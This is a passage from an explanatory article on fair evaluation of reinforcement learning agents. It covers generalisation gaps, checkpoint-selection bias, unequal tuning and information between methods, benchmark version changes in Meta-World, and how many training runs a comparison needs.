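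They also see a use for methods that shrink the gap only by lowering the training score. Such a method might raise test performance when combined with one that improves training, provided the two don't interfere.

A smaller gap between training and test scores may simply mean weaker learning. Keshari compared two network designs in StarPilot after 25 million steps and found a significant difference in their gaps. The difference came entirely from the training levels, where the design with the smaller gap averaged 28.9 and the other averaged 31.0. Their scores on held-out levels did not differ significantly. Cobbe and colleagues similarly note that some Procgen games have a small gap only because the agents do badly on both sets of levels.

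The gap also changes if the test set is easier or harder than the training set. In the example above, suppose the test levels were so easy that every policy scored 3 points more on them. A would score 9.0 on both sets and have no gap, although it would be no better at handling unfamiliar levels. If they were instead hard enough to lower B's score by 2 points, B's gap would grow from 0.7 to 2.7 without any additional memorisation. Different reward scales in training and testing cause the same problem.

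A random policy can help to detect such differences. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on Keshari's training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones, a gap of 0.39, which is small enough to be due to chance. After 8 million steps, the trained agents' gap was 1.54, and subtracting the random score from each side reduces it to 1.15. This correction is only approximate, because a level that is easy for random play isn't necessarily easy for a skilled agent. The gap also depends on how the agents choose actions. With greedy actions, the same agents had a gap of 0.71, but they scored below random play on both sets, so the smaller gap was not a sign of better transfer.

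### How the gap changes with more training contexts

In one of the founding experiments on this question, Cobbe and colleagues used CoinRun to compare a small three-layer network with a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. Every agent had the same total amount of training, so an agent with 100 training levels spent an average of 2.56 million steps on each, while one with 16,000 levels spent an average of 16,000. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which agents reached the coin, averaged over five runs, with gaps calculated before rounding.

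| Training levels | Small network: training | Test | Gap | Deeper network: training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

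With 100 training levels, the two networks had almost identical training and test scores. The deeper network did better on new levels only when there were more training levels. It needed about 4,000 to bring the gap between training and test scores below 2 points, whereas the small network needed 16,000.

The small network's gap also narrowed for two reasons. Between 100 and 4,000 levels it shrank by about 21 points, 12 from a better test score and 9 from a worse training score. A graph of the gap alone would make all 21 points look like improved generalisation.

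The number of training levels agents need to do as well in testing as in training depends on the game. In a set of randomly generated mazes, agents with 16,000 training levels succeeded in 99% of training attempts and 87% of test attempts, and the gap closed at 128,000 levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. The average test score rose from 2.2 to 15.2 over the same range.

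Cobbe and colleagues later found this late rise in training scores in many Procgen games, using training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In supervised learning, by contrast, more data usually makes the training set harder to fit. The researchers think a larger set of levels works as a natural curriculum, because easy levels teach skills that help with hard ones. They also trained agents on a single hard level in each of eight games, and after 200 million steps the average return was 0 in every game. An agent trained on too few contexts can therefore fail to learn even those contexts.

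Zeng and colleagues have since extended the question from new levels of one game to new kinds of problem. They trained four language models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each a type of task such as sorting or Sudoku, and tested them on the 50 environments left out of training. Training on more environments improved test performance for all four models. Because a single environment can generate unlimited problems, the improvement must come from variety and not just from more data. However, the study used only one collection of each size, so the results for the smallest collections may depend on which environments they contained.

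How much an agent benefits from more contexts also depends on the learning method, so a comparison at one training-set size may not hold at another. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) compares two methods for controlling robots with different bodies, using 25, 50, 75 and 100 training robots. The better method's lead on unseen robots grew with the number of training robots, especially on sloping ground. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, a simpler baseline matched the proposed planning agent, but only when given a new training task in every attempt.

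### Steps, updates or hours

Both scores on a learning curve also depend on what the horizontal axis measures. Keshari's 25-million-step agents trained for about three times as many steps as the 8-million-step ones, but they collected experience from 256 copies of the game instead of 16 and made only about a fifth as many updates to the network (about 381 compared with 1,953). The difference between the two groups in Heist therefore can't be attributed to the additional steps alone.

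Weltevrede and colleagues' Procgen graphs count the exploration steps at the start of each attempt, although the main agent doesn't learn from them. This is fair if interaction with the environment is the main constraint, but it partly explains why their method seems to learn slowly.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of axis affects a comparison of three algorithms. PPO learns only from recent experience, SAC (soft actor-critic) also reuses older experience, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and plans with it. The researchers trained all three on 18 simulated control tasks, such as walking, running and spinning an object with a finger, with six runs for each setup.

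SAC and TD-MPC2 generally learned in fewer interactions with the environment than PPO, but PPO often reached a high score in less time, particularly in the running and finger-spinning tasks. PPO used 2,048 copies of the environment at once, while the other two used one each. For example, an algorithm that needs 20 million steps at 100,000 steps per second finishes in 200 seconds, while one that needs only 1 million steps at 500 steps per second takes 2,000 seconds.

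The result compares the algorithms as they are usually configured, not their speed under equal conditions. Hamed and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing versions of SAC that also run many environments in parallel. They calculated the plotted times from the number of steps, using the average time per interaction over part of the training. On their logarithmic axis, this shifts each curve sideways without changing its shape, so the graph doesn't show any changes in speed during training.

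Their main graph against time also highlights the best of the six runs, with the others in a lighter shade, while their main graph against interactions highlights the average. Comparing only the highlighted lines therefore changes both the axis and the statistic. Using the best of six runs tends to favour algorithms whose results vary more between runs. If returns follow a normal distribution, the best of six is on average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. An algorithm with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 50 would have an expected best run of about 663, while one with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 150 would reach about 740. The best run is relevant to someone who can train six agents and keep one, but it doesn't show what to expect from a single run.

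The study also tested zero-shot transfer to altered physics. For each algorithm, the researchers trained agents with no variation in physics and with four levels of domain randomisation (varying properties such as mass and friction during training). They tested the agents in two sets of 15 environments, one with physics close to normal and one with physics further from normal. The table shows the ranges for mass, where 1 is normal.

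| Training variation | Mass in training | Covers the near-normal test (0.85–1.15)? | Covers the shifted test (0.70–0.85 and 1.15–1.30)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Only the normal value | No |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | Yes | No |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | Yes | Partly |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | Yes | Yes |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | Yes | Yes |

Randomisation sometimes helped each of the three algorithms, but did not consistently help any of them. It substantially improved SAC in walking and standing, but wider ranges reduced performance for several combinations of algorithm and task. Broad and extensive randomisation covered the conditions of the shifted test, yet did not consistently beat the narrower ranges there. In finger-spinning, narrow randomisation did well even though the shifted test lay outside its range. The researchers suggest that more variety makes the task harder to learn and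 leaves less experience of each condition.

These transfer results come from only the best training run for each setup. The spread in the graphs shows how one agent's score varied across the 15 test environments, so it can't be used to tell whether another training run would have given the same ranking. The evidence is enough to cast doubt on a simple rule such as "more randomisation is better", but too weak to establish small differences between algorithms.

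### Why learning and adaptation need separate graphs

S(T, k) denotes an agent's test score after T training steps and k attempts in the test context. The zero-shot learning curve plots this score against T with k fixed at 0, while an adaptation curve plots it against k with T fixed. In the following example, after 10 million training steps, agent A reaches the training and test scores given earlier.

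| Training steps | Score in training contexts | Test score with no earlier attempts | Test score after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 5 million | 8.0 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 10 million | 9.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Suppose a researcher plots the training scores and the final agent's adaptation as one continuous line, which rises to 9.0 during training, drops to 6.0 in unseen contexts and recovers to 7.5 as the agent adapts. The drop is the generalisation gap, and the agent would still score 9.0 if it returned to the training contexts. But the continuous line makes it look as if the agent forgot much of what it had learned and then partly relearned it.

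The joined line also hides how quickly the agent adapts. If each test attempt lasts 1,000 steps, ten attempts take 10,000 steps, or 0.1% of the training period. On a common axis, the improvement from 6.0 to 7.5 would look like a vertical jump, whether it took two attempts or ten. The line also looks like the record of one continuous run, although a proper test restarts the agent from the same checkpoint in every test context and averages the results.

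Two graphs avoid these problems. One shows training and zero-shot test scores against training steps, and the other shows test scores against attempts in the test context, with a separate line for each checkpoint. In the example, the second graph would show that training from 5 to 10 million steps raised the zero-shot score by only 0.1 but raised the score after ten attempts by 0.9. Nichol and colleagues found the same pattern in the Sonic games.

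## What makes a comparison unfair before any statistics are computed?

More training runs and more test levels make a score more precise, but they can't correct a comparison that favoured one agent from the start. The researchers may have used the test contexts to choose that agent, given it information that the others lacked, or put more effort into tuning its settings. They may also have compared scores from two versions of a benchmark that share a name.

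### Validation contexts

A researcher training an agent has to choose its hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update) and which checkpoint to keep. A fair test therefore needs three sets of contexts. The agent learns in the training contexts, the researcher compares candidates in the validation contexts, and only the chosen agent plays the test contexts. If a benchmark such as Procgen allows 200 levels in total, the researcher could train on 150 and validate on the other 50.

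Choosing a checkpoint by its test score means the evaluation is no longer zero-shot under Kirk and colleagues' definition, even if the agent never learns from the test, because the returns used to choose it are data from the test contexts. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which introduced a method for choosing an agent's training levels, also used test scores for selection, comparing different settings of the method by their average return on Procgen's test levels. The generator supplies so many levels that the settings are very unlikely to have overfit to particular ones, but the choice still used data from levels outside the training set.

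*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data. The paper reserves "zero-shot" for training one policy and deploying it unchanged. Many researchers instead train several policies, try them all in the target environment and report the best, often without stating how many attempts they made. They are using few-shot experience of the target environment to choose a policy, even though the agent itself doesn't learn from it.

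Jackson and colleagues propose plotting the score against the number of tuning attempts. They trained 20 policies per algorithm with randomly chosen settings, then repeatedly drew eight of them and simulated tuning by trying one policy per attempt. The graph shows the true average return of whichever policy looks best so far. ReBRAC ranked first at some number of attempts on five of nine datasets, and IQL did on four. Some curves temporarily fell as the attempts increased, because a few mediocre policies occasionally had very high returns and so looked best after a single try.

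### The best of ten checkpoints

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true score of 6.0, and each test estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.5. Each estimate is correct on average. But the highest of ten such values is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so

expected best score = 6.0 + 1.54 × 0.5 ≈ 6.77

Reporting the best of ten checkpoints makes a method look 0.77 points better than it is. A rival method with the same true score, tested at one checkpoint fixed in advance, would average 6.0 and appear worse. Adding training runs doesn't help if the researcher picks the best checkpoint in each one, because the average then converges to 6.77.

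Running four times as many test attempts per checkpoint would halve the bias to about 0.38, while choosing from a hundred checkpoints would raise it to about 1.25. The bias is smaller when checkpoints are tested on the same levels, because their errors are partly shared. If half of the error variance is common to all ten checkpoints, the bias falls to 0.54.

Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh levels removes the bias. If the checkpoints differ in quality, the new score still includes the real improvement from selection, but not the luck. The result still can't be called zero-shot, though, if the first set of levels also came from the test distribution.

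### Separate training runs for tuning

Luck in training can mislead in the same way as luck in testing. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) used automated search to tune standard algorithms, then trained new agents with the best settings found but different random seeds. One task was Acrobot, in which the agent swings a jointed arm upwards and loses a point for each time step it takes.

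With one training run per setting, a search program called DEHB found settings that lost only 71 points in tuning but an average of 341 in new runs. Random search's settings lost 78 points in tuning and 137 in new runs. Judging each setting by three runs narrowed random search's gap, with losses of 88 in tuning and 99 in new runs, but more runs did not always help. With five runs per setting, DEHB's settings lost 79 points in tuning and 465 in new runs.

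Eimer and colleagues consider it unfair to report a new method's results from its tuning runs but its baselines' results from fresh runs. They recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, for both the agent's initialisation and any variation in the environment. A researcher who holds out levels but reports the same training runs used for tuning has separated the environment variation but reused the initialisation seeds.

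Tuning hyperparameters on too few environments or runs also makes conclusions unstable. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings on two of six environments and then scored them on all six. The conclusions varied between experiments, and they varied more when each choice was based on three runs per setting instead of 100.

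### Choosing a model for contexts of a different kind

Validation contexts are most useful when they resemble the test contexts, but this is hard to arrange when the test is meant to be unlike anything in training. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) studied this problem in image classification, where a model trains on images from several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and must classify images from another. They compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, trying 20 settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices throughout.

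The Colored MNIST dataset contains handwritten digits whose colour is an unreliable clue to the label, because the link between colour and label changes across domains. The table shows the accuracy of two algorithms in the test domain. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises errors over all the training images, while invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features that support the same classifier in every domain.

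| Images used to choose the model | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's lead of nearly 12 points appears only when settings are chosen using the test domain. If one paper chose IRM's settings that way and another chose ERM's using the training domains, combining their results would show an 18-point lead for IRM. Across all seven datasets, no algorithm's average beat ERM's by more than one point under any of the three selection rules.

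Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They call selection on the test domain an "oracle" method and don't accept it as valid benchmarking. They do think it can show whether a promising algorithm is worth developing before anyone has found a realistic selection rule. Researchers who use it this way should label the results as oracle results, limit access to the test domain and give the baselines the same access. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each algorithm 20 checks on the test domain, one for the final checkpoint of each setting.

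Later work has tried to bring the validation data closer to the test data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) sets aside a whole environment for validation. In some of its experiments, the strength of a misleading clue in that environment falls between its strengths in the training and test environments. In reinforcement learning, a researcher who plans to test a robot on very slippery floors could similarly train it on rough floors and validate it on moderately slippery ones.

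The problem remains open in 2026. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares two ways of choosing a checkpoint from the same training runs. In one setting, a model was 1.03 points below the ERM baseline when checkpoints were chosen by accuracy on the training domains, and 2.80 points above it with oracle selection. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) keep all checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best validation accuracy and choose the one with the most reliable probabilities, using no test data. This changed average test accuracy by only 0.2 points, since the method is mainly meant to improve the probabilities.

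Reinforcement learning settings can also be chosen without access to the test environment. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces TOReL, which chooses them from recorded data alone. On a simulated walking task, a method that tuned by trying policies in the environment did not match TOReL within the number of attempts allowed.

### Unequal information and practice

Some comparisons give one agent practice and the other information. Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *ASPECT*, describe a system that reuses an old policy on a new task with the help of a language model. In one example, the policy has learned to pick up a blue box and must now pick up a yellow toy duck. ASPECT repeats the following steps as the agent acts:

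1. A program describes the current scene in words, including the duck and its position.
2. A language model receives the description, the old and new tasks and the rules of the environment. It rewrites the scene in terms of the old task, so the duck becomes a blue box.
3. An image generator combines the new description with the layout of the real scene to produce an imagined picture.
4. The old policy chooses an action as if the imagined picture were real, and the agent picks up the duck.

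The experiment compared ASPECT, which had no practice on the new tasks, with the same previously trained policies after further training on those tasks. This fine-tuning ran once for a limited number of steps and once until performance converged. The table shows successes out of ten, averaged over five runs. MiniWorld is a 3D simulator, MiniGrid is a 2D grid, and the last test involves lifting fragile objects.

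| Test | Limited practice | Fine-tuned, limited practice | ASPECT, no practice | Fine-tuned to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWorld, new object | 20,000 steps | 8.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| MiniWorld, new object and surroundings | 20,000 steps | 7.6 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| MiniWorld, new object, old target to be avoided | 20,000 steps | 5.6 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| MiniGrid, new object | 50,000 steps | 7.2 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
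| MiniGrid, new object and surroundings | 50,000 steps | 6.2 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| MiniGrid, new object, old target to be avoided | 50,000 steps | 3.4 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Fragile objects, weights swapped | 10,000 steps | 6.6 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Whether ASPECT beats fine-tuning depends on when fine-tuning stops. ASPECT leads in all seven tests if fine-tuning stops early and trails in all seven if it continues to convergence, although some of the differences are very small. A full adaptation curve is more informative because it can show how much practice the fine-tuned agent needs to catch up. Palattuparambil and colleagues plot the fine-tuning curves and acknowledge that fine-tuning eventually does slightly better.

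The two sides also had different information. In MiniWorld, the fine-tuned policies learned from images and rewards. ASPECT also received a written description of the task and a caption, generated from the simulator's data, that gave the type, distance and angle of each visible object. In another experiment, a model that can read images wrote the captions, and ASPECT still succeeded about 85% of the time. But that model also received the objects' types and locations from the simulator, and the researchers regenerated or corrected inaccurate captions. The experiment therefore shows that ASPECT can cope with varied wording, but it didn't test whether ASPECT can work without the simulator's data.

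Two more baselines would help explain the result. A fine-tuned agent given the same captions would show how much the extra information helps. Replacing the language model with a fixed rule that changes "yellow duckie" to "blue box" in every caption would show how much the model contributes beyond a substitution that a person could write by hand.

The verdict also depends on whether the comparison includes the language model's prior knowledge. ASPECT used no practice on the new task, while the fine-tuned policies used thousands of steps. But the language model had already learned from an enormous amount of text what ducks and boxes are and that an agent can pick up either. Whether to count that learning is much the same question as whether to count an agent's source training. Whether the test material itself appeared in the model's pretraining data is a separate question.

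A good defence of such comparisons is that deployed systems do use outside knowledge. A company that needs a robot to handle a new object can use an existing language model, and has no reason to avoid it just to make a comparison fair. Kirk and colleagues likewise expect real applications to add domain knowledge and extra data to zero-shot methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider prior knowledge sensible for naturally occurring data, but off-limits in artificial tests whose designers already know which features will carry over. For example, a model trained on rotated copies of each digit has already seen the kind of change that a test of rotated digits introduces.

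This defence supports comparing complete systems. Someone who already has the captions and the language model can conclude from the table that ASPECT saves a good deal of practice. The table is much weaker evidence that rewriting scenes transfers a policy better than fine-tuning does, because the two methods started with different information.

### Unequal tuning

A new method can also win because its inventors tuned it more carefully than its rivals. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning matters for ten algorithms that learn from recorded data, trying about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. On 49 datasets, they could also run the original code with published or recommended settings. IQL did worse than BCQ with those settings but better after the new tuning.

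In 92% of the combinations examined, or 83% without outliers, scores varied more between settings than between training runs with the same settings. Extra runs of a badly tuned baseline therefore make the estimate of its score more precise but don't correct for the bad tuning. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so repeated runs become more important once the tuning is adequate. In the continuous-control tasks, such as simulated robots, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle.

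Omi and colleagues chose settings by their scores in the target environment, so their results are not zero-shot by Jackson and colleagues' definition. The comparison between algorithms can still be fair, because most of them had the same number of trials.

A comparison can be unfair even when the methods share the same settings, because one may still get more tuning than another. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows its baselines' tuning procedure and copies all the settings that the methods share. This may put the new method at a disadvantage, since the shared values were chosen for the baselines. But the new method also has six additional settings, which give it more chances to score well by luck. Two of them, with two and three candidate values, allow six combinations. If all six were equally good and each score had a standard error of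 0.5, the highest score would be about 0.63 points too high. The researchers kept the number of candidate values small to limit this kind of overfitting.

In few-shot comparisons, researchers also have to tune the settings for learning in the test context. Large updates may suit an agent that starts from scratch but quickly destroy useful behaviour in a pretrained one. If both agents use an update size tuned only for the from-scratch agent, pretraining may seem worthless, and if it was tuned only for the pretrained agent, pretraining may seem better than it is. Researchers should tune each agent separately, with the same number of trials, and choose settings by how well the agent adapts in validation contexts.

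Palattuparambil and colleagues trained their source policies with a software library's default settings, without extensive tuning. One of their other baselines, based on successor features, learned nothing useful in MiniWorld even with practice on the test tasks. That result is weak evidence against successor features, because the settings may have caused the failure. Researchers should check that a baseline can learn this kind of task at all before using it in a comparison.

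Eimer and colleagues ask researchers to give every method the same tuning budget and equally broad search ranges, and to report where any reused settings came from. Researchers sometimes justify tuning only the new method by saying that the baseline's published settings already reflect years of work, which can be true. Eimer and colleagues report that the designers of IDAAC, an algorithm for Procgen, used 810 training runs to tune it by hand, so a new method with 50 trials would have had less tuning. However, automated search with 64 runs generally matched or beat those settings on three Procgen games, so the number of runs is only a rough measure of tuning effort. Published settings also often transfer poorly to other environments.

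### When the benchmark changes

Different papers may report scores from different tests under the same benchmark name. This is well documented for Meta-World, a robot-arm benchmark whose developers replaced the original reward functions (V1) with a new set (V2). For picking up an object and placing it at a goal, the highest reward per time step fell from about 1,200 to 10. Papers report the share of tasks that agents complete, so the scores don't show which rewards were used. But agents learn from the rewards, and V2 made learning easier for many algorithms.

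*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) ran several algorithms on both versions, with ten training runs each. The table compares their success rates on ten tasks with those in an earlier paper. The three algorithms in the table are network designs for learning many tasks at once.

| Algorithm | Earlier paper | New runs, V1 rewards | New runs, V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
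| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

The earlier paper ranked MOORE first and Soft Modularization last, 17 points behind. When all three methods used V2 rewards, Soft Modularization scored slightly higher than MOORE, and PaCo was last. Soft Modularization's old score almost exactly matches its new V1 result, so the earlier paper seems to have compared its V1 score with the other methods' V2 scores.

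The change in rewards explains only part of the reversal. Soft Modularization gained about 13 points from V2, which would still have left it 4 points behind MOORE's published score. The rest of the reversal comes from MOORE, which scored 5.5 points lower in the new runs than in the earlier paper. Small differences in the code or luck in training could explain that drop.

These agents were tested on the tasks they had trained on, but changing the rewards also affected results in a test of transfer. McLean and colleagues trained MAML and RL² on 10 or 45 tasks and scored them on five others after ten practice attempts. With V2 rewards, the two methods did not differ significantly. With V1 rewards, MAML did about as well as it had with V2, but RL² did much worse, probably because it receives the raw rewards as an input and their scale varied widely. Comparing MAML with an old RL² score from V1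 could therefore make a change in the benchmark look like a difference in the ability to adapt.

Some researchers did notice that the rewards had changed. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explains that its baseline scores differ from the original Meta-World results because of the new rewards, and links to the code change. McLean and colleagues have since released a version of Meta-World that lets users choose either set of rewards. They ask researchers to state which version they used and to run baselines themselves instead of copying old numbers.

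The advantage of copying a published score is that it usually reflects the best efforts of the method's inventors, while a rival's reimplementation may be worse. McLean and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of another method, PCGrad, probably because the version of Meta-World used to produce them is no longer available. Reporting both the published score and a new run on the current version lets readers see any discrepancy.

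The same benchmark can produce different winners if papers use different parts of it. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets. The overall winner lost first place in about 24% of subsets of 12 datasets, a typical size for a published evaluation, and in 15% of subsets of 20. By searching these subsets, the researchers could put any of three algorithms clearly first. A researcher who can't run the full benchmark should therefore choose the subset before seeing any results.

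## How many training runs does a comparison need?

Even in a fair comparison, one method can win because its training runs happened to go well. The number of runs needed to rule this out depends mainly on how large the difference between the methods is relative to the spread between runs of the same method. Under standard assumptions, a researcher needs 6 runs per method to detect a difference of twice that spread, but 64 to detect a difference of half that spread. Many papers use between three and ten runs per method.

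### Why identical code gives different agents

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the causes of variation between training runs to nature and nurture. A neural network usually starts with random weights, so two agents differ before either has acted. They then see different data, because exploratory actions are partly random and the environment may be too. Algorithms that store experience often also learn from it in random order.

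These differences can grow because the agent's behaviour determines what data it collects next. Suppose one agent happens to find the exit of a maze on its tenth attempt and another on its thousandth. The first can spend the rest of training improving its route, while the second may run out of time.

Training twice with the same random seed can produce different agents. Most networks are trained on graphics processors (GPUs), which add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change between runs. Because computers round their results, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 can differ from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) in the last digit. A difference that small can change which of two nearly equal actions the agent chooses, after which the runs diverge. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained an algorithm called DER on a set of Atari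 games in two batches of 100 runs, with the same seeds in both. A seed's score in one batch was only weakly correlated with its score in the other.

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines sources of randomness separately. This kind of control helps researchers find bugs and repeat an experiment exactly. But as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how an algorithm would perform with other seeds, and a fixed set of seeds may favour one algorithm over another.

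### One algorithm that looks like two

In the best-known demonstration of this problem, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a statistical test comparing them across all of training gave an average p-value of 0.0016.

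This shows that such a split can occur, but not how often. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the groups will differ much more in some splits than in others. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated the rate in *How Many Random Seeds?* by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and testing for a difference. With five runs in each group, Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, found a false difference slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time. A test based on the bootstrap, a resampling method, did so about 10% of the time.

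A single planned comparison with a suitable test is therefore not especially likely to produce a false alarm, even with five runs. The risk rises quickly with more comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. Henderson and colleagues also found papers that reported only the best few runs, which biases the result before any test.

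### Calculating the number of runs

A comparison with too few runs is also likely to miss real differences. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. The calculation uses the standardised difference, d, which is the difference between the two methods' true average scores divided by the standard deviation between runs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs per method is approximately

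n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula treats the standard deviation as known. The numbers in the table are slightly higher because they allow for estimating it from the same runs. The last two columns show the power reported in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), which simulated the t-test with normally distributed scores.

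| Standardised difference | Approximate formula | Runs per method for 80% power | Power with 5 runs | Power with 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 6 | 79% | 99% |
| 1 | 15.7 | 17 | 28% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 62.8 | 64 | 11% | 18% |

Colas and colleagues recommend 5 to 10 runs for the first of these three differences, about 20 for the second and about 100 for the third. The last figure is well above 64, probably because they simulated 50 and 100 runs but no number in between.

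The calculation is the same for success rates. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, applies the approximate formula to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. A 5-point improvement takes 16 runs per method to detect, a 3-point improvement takes 44, and a 2-point improvement takes 99.

Low power also tends to exaggerate the differences researchers do find. With five runs per method, the measured difference must be at least 1.46 estimated standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, a significant result will therefore usually overstate it by a factor of about three.

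### What the calculation assumes

The table assumes that the runs are independent, that scores are roughly normally distributed with similar spread for both methods, and that the researcher planned one comparison in advance. Testing each of Procgen's 16 games separately violates the last assumption. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by 16 to keep the chance of finding a false difference in any game below 5%. For a standardised difference of 1, this raises the requirement from 17 runs per game to about 31.

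Skewed scores can also raise the t-test's false-positive rate. In the 2019 simulations, it rose to about 10% in some comparisons involving a skewed distribution, and adding runs did not always correct this. Colas and colleagues suggest Welch's test with a stricter significance level, such as 1%, when the distribution is in doubt. At that level, detecting a standardised difference of 1 takes about 25 runs per method.

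The researcher also has to know the standard deviation before choosing the number of runs. In a worked example, Colas and colleagues used five pilot runs of each of two variants of DDPG, another standard algorithm. The averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. They calculated that a one-sided test, which detects a difference in only one direction, had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of this size with five runs and a 19% chance with ten. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs to bring the chance down to 19%.

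Small pilots give imprecise estimates of the standard deviation and, on average, underestimate it. In another example from Colas and colleagues, a plausible estimation error with five pilot runs led to choosing 7 runs when 17 were needed. They recommend 20 pilot runs and a final number of runs higher than the calculation gives. The difference measured in the pilot is just as uncertain, so it is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

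No formula can correct for failures that are missing from the sample. Patterson and colleagues describe a deep Q-network that did very badly in about 5% of its runs on a simple navigation task. About 60% of ten-run experiments would contain no such failure and would therefore overestimate the average score and underestimate the spread. Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs captured the variation in their example and 30 gave an accurate average. Even with 30 runs, there is a 21% chance of seeing no failures, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 59 runs.

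### Getting more from a few runs

Few researchers can do dozens of training runs on every game in a large benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues studied how much researchers can conclude from fewer runs by reanalysing Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which agents train for 100,000 steps per game. Most published results came from three or five runs. Agarwal's team trained each of five recent algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of those runs to see how the results would have varied.

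Papers usually averaged each game's runs and reported the median over the games. This median varied so much that Agarwal and colleagues estimate it would take 50 to 100 runs per game to measure it precisely. It was also biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the median with 100 by 0.03 points, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over another algorithm, DrQ. Their runs also suggested that DER was better than OTR, although the published scores had ranked OTR higher.

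They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of the scores after pooling all games and runs. Suppose a method has these eight normalised scores, from four runs on each of two games:

0.0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 4.0

Dropping the lowest two and the highest two leaves 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the IQM is 0.65. The ordinary mean is 1.0, half of which comes from the score of 4.0. In the Atari data, the IQM had much narrower confidence intervals than the median and required far fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

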